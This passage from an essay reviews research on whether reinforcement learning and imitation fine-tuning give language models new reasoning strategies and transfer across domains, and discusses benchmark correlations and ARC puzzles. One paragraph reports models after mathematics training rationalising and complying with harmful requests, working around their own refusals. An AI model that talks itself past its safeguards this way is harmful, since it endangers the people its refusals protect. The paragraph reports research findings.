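Yue and colleagues' other main evidence is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average next-token loss. The base model gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, meaning that it gave their tokens high probability on average. They tested only two problems, and an average can hide a few crucial steps that the base model is unlikely to take. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.01. The perplexity is only about 5% higher than if it gave those ten a probability of 1, but the base model is 10²⁰ times less likely to write the whole solution.

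*ProRL* (2025) reported the opposing result. Liu, Diao and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), this longer training extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for it. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99% makes it succeed 82% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice nobody could have got the whole solution from it.

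### A few decisions in each solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a solution where reinforcement learning makes the difference. They used a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters, a version they had trained from it, and 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. They did this at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average response.

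| How the solution was written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 | 40.0 |

These few tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain on a single attempt. The first word alone, which the trained model nearly always used, recovered 35%. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait", accuracy fell to 4.5%. On problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements in successful solutions were changes to ordinary words.

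The trained model therefore seems to have learned what to write at particular points, not just to reflect more often. But this doesn't show that it found solutions the base model couldn't. With 256 attempts, the two models scored about the same, at 61.4% and 61.6%. The hybrid scored 67.5%, which, given the margin of error, is clearly higher than the trained model's score but not clearly higher than the base model's. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results don't establish that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning paths.

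### Combining string functions

Nobody can be sure which mathematical strategies a base model picked up in pretraining. To avoid this problem, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used artificial functions on strings in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). For example, if f moves the first letter of a string to the end and g turns letters into capitals, then g(f(card)) is ARDC. Yuan and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning on such compositions could also handle more deeply nested ones that they had never seen.

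Other researchers have found similar gains. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 functions and found that reinforcement learning substantially improved results on new compositions of various depths. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked real mathematics problems by building the answer to one into the next. Across four model sizes, accuracy on chains of three problems was 10 to 29 points higher after training on pairs than after training on single problems. For the smallest model, it was 69.4% rather than 40.3%.

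*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the length of a problem from its structure, because a longer chain can simply repeat the same kind of step. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models handled more numbers and arrangements of operations that were absent from training. They remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 2 × (3 + (8 − (5 − 1))), even when the depth of nesting was the same. The models had therefore learned to combine operations in ways that went beyond the training examples, but not equally well for all structures.

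Training on skills separately is much less effective for teaching models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills without ever requiring both in one problem. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

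### Running functions backwards

Composing functions only requires a model to apply them in order. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) chose a task that a model can solve with a good or a bad strategy. The prompt gives an output and the code of a function on strings of digits, and asks for several inputs that produce that output.

One of their functions adds the first and last digits of the input, takes the remainder after division by 5, and puts it first. It then copies the middle digits, also reduced to their remainders, and drops the last digit. Suppose the output is 424331344. The two strategies are:

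- Derivation: the middle of the input can be 24331344, and the first and last digits must add up to 4, or to 4 more than a multiple of 5. This immediately gives 0243313444, 1243313443 and 2243313442.
- Enumeration: write down a complete ten-digit input, run the function on it, and try another if the output is wrong. Of the 10 billion possible inputs, 5,120 work, so a random guess succeeds about once in 2 million tries.

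Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions for which several inputs give the same output. They used 18 to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and kept 6 for testing. The basic test used these six functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers required, as in training. Pang and Wang call it in-distribution, although the functions themselves were new, because they shared many building blocks with the training functions. Four further tests departed from training in these ways:

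- More answers: the model had to find three to six inputs.
- Longer outputs: the output had six to ten digits.
- Both of these changes together.
- Length change: six other functions made the output one digit longer or shorter than the input, as in the example. In training, the two always had the same length.

The model scored about 91% on the basic test and used derivation 85% of the time. It still scored above 80% when it had to give more answers. On the other three tests, it used derivation less than half the time, and its score fell to 6% with the length-changing functions. Most failures were loops in which the model tried one string after another until it ran out of space.

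Pang and Wang call this strategy collapse. The model was capable of derivation and had learned to use it, so neither a weak base model nor a trick for winning rewards explains the change. The cause may be that the model committed to a strategy before it analysed the problem. Before the model had written any reasoning, a linear probe of its internal activity could predict to some extent which strategy it would use, even among problems with the same function.

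The remedy was adding training problems that look less like the test. Half of the new training set used functions that produce each output from exactly one input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to each digit. These problems never required several answers, and by Pang and Wang's measures they were not harder overall. Performance on the basic test stayed the same. On the length-changing functions, the use of derivation rose from 48% to 93%, averaged over three runs, and the score rose from 5% to 22%. Adding more functions of the original kind did not have this effect, so greater variety doesn't explain the gains.

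A score of 22% is still low for a model that nearly always chooses the better strategy. The change in strategy also can't account for the whole improvement. In the main run, the first model used derivation 48% of the time and scored 6%, so even if all its correct answers came from derivation, it scored only 12.5% when using it. The second model used derivation 92% of the time, which at that rate would give a score of about 11%, but it scored 25%. It had probably also become better at derivation.

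The model still had trouble carrying out the steps. When three quarters of the training problems had a single answer, it derived answers even more often but scored lower. It made more arithmetic mistakes and sometimes gave too few answers. In one case it worked out the first few digits, wrote that it would solve for the rest similarly, and then gave two wrong answers.

The evidence comes from one model. Pang and Wang also tried Llama 3.1 8B, which reached only 27% on the basic test, and a newer Qwen model, which reached 98% after just 20 training steps. They excluded both because neither was suitable for studying how a strategy develops, so it's unclear how common strategy collapse is in stronger models.

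### How a reward for the answer can favour good steps

Although every token in an attempt gets the same score, Pang and Wang show why reinforcement learning can still teach a model to prefer efficient steps. Write p(s) for the chance that the current model will finish correctly after it has written the text s. If the next token turns s into s′, then averaged over many attempts that token's credit is

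Δp = p(s′) − p(s).

A token that makes success more likely gets positive credit on average, while a useless token appears in successes and failures alike, so its credit averages out to zero. Suppose a model derives the answer in half its attempts and enumerates in the other half, and succeeds 90% of the time when it derives but 30% when it enumerates. Its overall success rate is 60%, so on average the token that commits it to derivation gets +0.3, the one that commits it to enumeration gets −0.3, and a token that restates the question gets zero.

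They also measure how much a solution has to narrow down the possibilities:

D = log₂(number of possible answers / number of correct answers).

In the ten-digit example, D is about 21 bits. Each failed guess rules out one candidate, while one step of derivation can rule out most of them. Another function outputs the differences between neighbouring digits, treating the last digit as next to the first. Of the 100 two-digit inputs, 16 give the output 22, so a guess works about one time in six and D is only 2.6 bits. If only one input were correct, a guess would work one time in 100. Guessing therefore earns reward less often on problems with a single answer, which widens the gap in credit between guessing and derivation.

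The theory predicts that other ways of making guesses less effective will also encourage derivation. Pang and Wang tested this by lowering the limit on reasoning from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and, separately, by forbidding certain digits in the answer. Both changes made the model use derivation more, though neither gave the best overall scores.

The formula only describes credit on the training problems. The rewards on those problems were enough for the first model to learn derivation, and it did. The theory doesn't explain why the model stopped using derivation when the functions changed. That seems to depend on which features of a problem the model had learned to associate with derivation, which the training rewards didn't determine.

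### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled pretraining as well. They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of rewriting steps. Each rule replaces a group of letters with a single letter or does the reverse. With the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", the model can reduce bae to bc and then to a. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens.

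The researchers made problems harder by making them longer. At level 1, the ordinary solution fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, at level 3 two steps, and so on. The table shows how many of 16 problems at each level the pretrained model solved in 1,024 attempts.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at all five levels with only 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, though its pretraining data contained only single steps. For example, it rewrote bae directly as a, or made two separate replacements at once. These valid shortcuts started becoming more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had found.

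The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could also have cheated with invalid rewrites. Whether it did so depended on the training method. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. Fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts, because it copies everything in a successful attempt, including steps that were wrong but did no harm. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. If n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures, training pushes the model towards that step in proportion to

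k₊/n − k₋/(G − n).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning discourages it. Fine-tuning on the successes would teach the model to copy the shortcut, because half of those examples contain it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits. First, supervised fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time. This version rarely solved circuits that needed more steps than the limit allowed, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never demonstrated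 or required this. ("Y xor Y" is always false, because "xor" is true only when its two inputs differ.)

This is good evidence against the strict view that reinforcement learning only selects complete solutions that the base model already produces. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and with more tokens the starting models might have solved many of them one step at a time. The new strategy was a shorter way to do something familiar, which is a smaller advance than learning to solve a new kind of problem.

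### Conditions that reconcile the results

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained directly on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Models that first learned from worked examples of compositions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% with half the training. *RL Grokking Recipe* likewise reports that training in stages took a model to 100% on a family of artificial problems designed to need new strategies.

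Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the same idea to competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, they sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed. They next fine-tuned it on worked solutions to ten problems that it could barely solve and ten that it could not solve in 256 attempts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem 256 times.

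The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this gain isn't due to reinforcement learning alone. Some of the starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and 23% within 256 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues measured 20% on a single attempt for the base version of that model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish and present answers under the test's settings.

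Training problems also have to be harder than those the model can already solve reliably. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model arithmetic modulo 11 with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. It learned from worked solutions that went forwards, backwards or, in a mixed set, in either direction at random. These problems took two to five steps, and the table gives accuracy in percent on problems of six to nine steps.

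| Worked solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2 to 5 steps | After training on 6 to 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

On the easier problems, reinforcement learning helped only the model already trained on both strategies, mainly by teaching it when to use each. On the harder problems, it also improved the strategies themselves. The model trained only on backward reasoning went from 39% to 96% on problems suited to that strategy, but it never developed forward reasoning and stayed at 12% on the others.

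The starting model must therefore already have the right abilities, and knowing each step separately may not be enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. Models that had seen such sequences later developed shortcuts more readily than models that had seen about as many reductions but fewer in a row.

This may also explain a conflict over composition. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts succeeded only if the earlier worked solutions had included some with two parts. They note a tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that models can learn to compose skills they already have. Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which, as Abdulsalam and colleagues point out, may already have known something about composition. Problems with three or more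 parts may also have been too hard to start with, if the model almost never solved one.

The same conditions account for much of the original dispute. Most of the mathematical models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained on GSM8K and a similar set called MATH, and the base models could already solve most such problems with enough attempts. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 94% of a MATH test set within 256 attempts. A model can do well in training on such problems without developing anything new, whereas ProRL's gains appeared where the base model was weak. This explanation is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues trained on a different set of problems and their model still only matched its base model at 256 attempts.

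## Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

The string and logic experiments tested models on problems similar to those used in their reinforcement learning. A more direct test of whether training produces only domain-specific skill is to train a model on mathematics alone and test it on other subjects. If the model learns general reasoning, its scores in programming, science or law should also rise. Sutskever's view implies that they will rise much less than the mathematics scores.

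### One set of problems, two ways of learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. They sorted 12 benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and non-reasoning tasks (such as answering questions about a passage). For each group they averaged the relative gain,

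(new score − old score) / old score,

over the group's benchmarks. The transferability index is a group's average gain divided by the gain in mathematics, times 100. An index of 50 means that the group improved half as much, proportionally, as mathematics did, and a negative index means that it got worse.

Some of the models learned by reinforcement learning and others by imitating worked solutions. On non-reasoning tasks, the index was negative for all nine imitation models listed and positive for five of the six reinforcement-learning models. The comparison is not quite fair, because all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, while seven of the nine imitation models started from versions that could already follow instructions and so had more ability to lose.

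Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One version wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. The other imitated a larger Qwen model's solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
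|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

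The reinforcement-learning version had an index of 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for non-reasoning tasks. The non-reasoning index depends heavily on CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a gain of 182%, while the other three benchmarks gained between 1% and 14%. The index for other reasoning depends on the planning benchmark in the same way.

Some of these scores probably don't measure reasoning. The base model got 10.7% on multiple-choice planning questions, which is worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to answer in a form that the test software accepted. The same goes for the imitation model's 2.3% on HaluEval, where guessing should get about half right. The science and programming scores are better evidence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised them by 15 and 11 points, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned only mathematics.

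### Why a model's own solutions do less damage

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each version had moved from the base model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two sets of next-token probabilities, p and q:

D = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)), with the sum running over all tokens x.

This measure is zero if p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. On the instruction-following benchmark, it was 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning version and 0.283 for a version trained to imitate short solutions. The researchers also asked the models to write a resignation email. Reinforcement learning changed the rank of 14 tokens in the reply, while imitating long solutions changed the rank of 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution.

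The later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether the model learns from text generated by its current version (on-policy training) or from text that comes from elsewhere (off-policy training). On-policy training transferred better with both rewards and supervised learning, so the benefit did not come from reinforcement learning itself.

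The loss may explain this. If a teacher wrote a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score is −0.99, so training pushes the score up strongly, even if the word has nothing to do with the mathematics. A model seldom writes such words itself. When training uses rewards, words that don't affect success also get no push on average. On-policy training can therefore leave most predictions unchanged, which fits the earlier finding that replacing about 4% of a base model's tokens recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

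In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined five component skills (calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors) in models trained in these two ways. Reinforcement learning kept the five skills fairly even, while imitation tended to improve one or two and push others below the base model's level. But both kinds of training transferred at most weakly to non-reasoning tasks, which is another reason not to rely on the index of 29.3.

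### Law, medicine and missing facts

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. They tested 18 open models, and the earlier versions developers had trained them from, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

Individual changes varied widely around these averages, from −28 to +30 points, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they were trained on. The average gap between a model's results inside and outside its training domains was 6.1 points, but the median was about 2.5.

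Their own experiments are more informative. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, finance and medicine, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics also helped with programming but lowered scores on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Overall accuracy outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so the direction of the effect depended on the starting model.

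The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved at mathematics and got worse in its own domain. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. A simpler explanation for the lack of progress in its own domain is that the model lacked the necessary facts. A reward indicates whether an answer was right, which is little help to a model that has never learned the relevant law. Its reasoning could improve a good deal without improving its answers to legal questions.

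*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tries to separate knowledge from reasoning in medicine. It scores whether the facts in a chain of thought are correct and, separately, how much information the steps add towards the answer. Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did not transfer this ability well to medicine, even after further training by imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation still raised medical accuracy, because the models needed the knowledge, but across mathematics and medicine it reduced how much information the steps added by an average of 38.9%. Reinforcement learning helped by removing wrong or irrelevant facts from the chain of thought. Missing facts are therefore a large part of the problem, though a model can also improve by choosing better among the facts it already has.

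Huan and colleagues' results fit this better than their headline suggests. Their reinforcement-learning model more than quadrupled its AIME score but gained only 2.6 points on medical exams. The studies also differ in that Huan and colleagues trained a base model, which can improve on almost any test by learning to write out its reasoning and finish with a clear answer. Hu and colleagues excluded models trained directly from base models, so theirs had probably already made most of those gains.

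### The dip and the recovery

The case against imitation looks weaker when training lasts longer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, the model showed large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, much as Huan and colleagues had found.

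They then continued training to eight passes. On several benchmarks outside mathematics, including programming, science and instruction following, performance fell at first, recovered, and finished above the base model. Answer length moved roughly in the opposite direction. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas, but later its answers became shorter and more often correct. The model seems to have copied the look of careful reasoning before learning when to use such reasoning.

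Huan and colleagues limited imitation training to 1.5 passes over the data, or about 140 steps, to match their reinforcement-learning run, while Ren and colleagues trained for 640 steps. Researchers who stop training during the dip will conclude that imitation doesn't transfer.

Repetition mattered more than variety. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for a single pass over 20,000, with both runs taking 640 steps of the same size. But with a high learning rate that never fell, training for 16 passes eventually lowered performance on most benchmarks, including mathematics.

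The choice of solutions had a large effect too. This table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent after eight passes over different data.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the exploratory part | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
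| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long solutions to Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The last row is for Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section. It needs only the four basic operations, yet training on it almost tripled the model's AIME score and added 9 points in science. The model can't have learned competition mathematics or chemistry from the puzzle, so the improvement must have come from the method used in the solutions, which try a combination, check the result and go back if it fails.

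The starting model has to be good enough to benefit from this training. Training on Countdown raised the score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, only from 53.7% to 54.5% on a set of MATH problems. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing even from the long mathematics solutions. Countdown probably taught the stronger models to make better use of what they had learned in pretraining. That is still transfer, since a habit from one domain helped in others, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning created a general ability from nothing.

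Training on mathematics can also transfer unwanted habits. Ren and colleagues gave the models harmful requests before and after training. Before training, 6.3% of replies contained a self-justification such as "for educational purposes". This rose to 67.3% after training on the long mathematics solutions, and to 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the exploratory part. The models also complied more often. The researchers suggest that training strengthened a habit of working around obstacles, which came to include the model's own tendency to refuse.

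In a comparison with the same problems and the same number of updates, imitation beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results elsewhere were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that imitation is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. The result does rule out the simple claim that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. On-policy training still looks safer for a model's existing abilities, since it avoids most of the early damage.

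Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gap between mathematics and other domains widened during reinforcement learning and then levelled off, with no recovery. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters, about the size at which Ren and colleagues found no real recovery either. Model size may explain the conflict, but the training methods also differed, and no experiment has varied size and method separately.

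### Why benchmark scores rise together

Outsiders can't run such experiments on the leading commercial models. They do have benchmark scores for each release, and these tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between the ways that pairs of benchmarks rank models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

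People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to account for this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

A common way to extract such a factor is principal component analysis. It puts all the scores on the same scale and looks for the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. If n benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, this sum weights them equally and accounts for

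(1 + (n − 1) · r) / n

of the total variance. With ten benchmarks and r = 0.73, that is 76%. Using a closely related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a recent set of frontier models. These percentages sound like a discovery about how models work, but they mostly restate that the correlations are high.

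To decide how many factors to keep, researchers repeat the calculation on random numbers and discard any factor no larger than chance would produce. Both studies kept only one factor.

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single factor. It gives each model one capability score and places 41 benchmarks on the same scale by difficulty. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the index relies on overlaps between them. If models A and B took an old test and models B and C took a new one, A and C can be compared through B. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, states that using one number per model is an assumption and that a model may lead in coding while trailing in another area.

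Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the single number doesn't capture. The first component explained about half the variance in this larger but less complete set of scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that do well at computer use and office tasks but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

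### One ability, or data for every domain

The Claudiness essay offers two explanations for the common factor, and both would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all these tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose a model's mathematics score is t + u and its programming score is t + v. Here t stands for everything that improves from one generation of models to the next, while u and v are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The correlation between the two scores is

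var(t) / (var(t) + 1).

For models released over many years, var(t) might be 3, which gives a correlation of 0.75, while for models from a single year it might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2. These correlations could arise even if mathematics did not help with programming, because t could be a larger budget spent on both. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Differences in model size have the same effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models in which the leading factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

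The fine-tuning experiments test whether abilities are shared or separate by training one and measuring the effect on others. If all abilities depended on the same general reasoning, mathematics training should have raised medical and legal scores too, whereas if they were entirely separate, training on a number puzzle should not have helped with graduate-level science. The results fall between these predictions, with good transfer to programming and science but little to subjects that depend on specialised facts. However, these results concern only fine-tuning. Pretraining on varied text could build much more shared ability than a few hundred steps of training on mathematics can.

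Developers can also get broad improvement without much transfer by training on many domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* assembled 92,000 problems from six domains, including logic, science and table reading, and found that simply training on the mixture worked well. If a company does this on a large scale, its models will look general on every benchmark whose domain it covered.

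The essay slightly favours the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The essay considers it stronger evidence that developers spend heavily on specialised training data. I think that spending shows only that transfer is incomplete, since a company may pay for direct training even when other training already brings some improvement. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for, as the ARC puzzles were meant to be.

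### Training on the test questions

Even a benchmark with no leaked questions may say little about generality. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training set with reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves. Their measure is the oracle performance gap,

(A_test − A_train) / A_test,

where A_test and A_train are the accuracies on the test set after training on the test set and on the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

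| Benchmark | Before training | After a tenth of the training set | After the full training set | After the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

The gap is almost zero everywhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from fitting the benchmark. The result could also be interpreted as near-perfect generalisation, since the model did almost as well on new questions as it would have done after practising on them.

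I think both descriptions overlook what the results show about the training. The model still got 26% of the MATH questions wrong after training on those same questions, so it hadn't memorised the answers, perhaps because it learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. On HeadQA, a tenth of the training set produced most of a 23-point gain, and that is far too little data to learn medicine from. The model more likely learned how to approach and answer that kind of question, which any sample of such questions teaches equally well.

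A developer can therefore raise a benchmark score nearly as much by training on enough similar problems as by training on the test itself. The higher score is legitimate, since the model really is better at such questions. But it measures only in-distribution performance, not how the model would do on a different kind of problem.

Chen and colleagues tested how quickly the gains fade by training models on 2,000 problems with similar content, then testing them on five sets that were progressively less similar to those problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set and lost 2.5 on the farthest. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss is about two questions and may be chance. The steady decline across all five sets, which also appeared in a smaller model, is stronger evidence that the gains fade.

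Averages can also hide differences between models. The researchers trained five models, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty level, and the models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical, between 78.6 and 80.1%. But training on hard problems carried over to easy ones much better than the reverse. On the easiest problems, the model trained at that level beat the average of the other four by 2.6 points, while on the hardest problems, the model trained at that level led by 9.1 points.

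In their last test, Chen and colleagues changed a rule of mathematics, for instance by putting addition before multiplication. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and in one example it used the ordinary rule instead of the new one. This resembles GPT-4's trouble with base 9. But they give no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so the weakness may have arisen in pretraining.

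## The ARC puzzles and games, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles meant to be impossible to prepare for. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. A program that becomes superhuman at Go after millions of practice games is very skilled, but under this definition that skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Of Sutskever's two students, the one who did very well after 100 hours of practice would count as the more intelligent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a general intelligence as one that efficiently learns new skills and solves problems it was not designed or trained for.

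Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out from only a few demonstrations, usually about three. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with the correct output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce the whole output. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only "core knowledge" such as what an object is, which children typically acquire before the age of four. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers haven't published.

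### A puzzle in words

In this made-up example, each input is a black grid with two coloured shapes, and each output is the same grid with one shape removed.

| Demonstration | Shape on the left | Shape on the right | Shape that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, 4 cells | Blue, 2 cells | Red |
| 2 | Blue, 5 cells | Green, 3 cells | Blue |
| 3 | Red, 2 cells | Green, 6 cells | Green |

"Keep the red shape" fits only the first demonstration. "Keep the shape on the left" fits the first two but not the third. "Keep the largest shape" fits all three. If the test input has a yellow shape with three cells, a grey shape with four and an orange shape with one, only the grey shape should remain.

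But "remove the smallest shape" also fits all three demonstrations, and it would leave both the yellow and the grey shape. A test-taker could use one attempt on each answer. The designers want the output to be fully inferable, so a real puzzle would probably include a demonstration with three shapes.

Practice on other puzzles can teach someone which kinds of rule to try first, even though it can't reveal this puzzle's rule. This matters for interpreting the later scores.

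### The grid puzzles, 2019 to 2026

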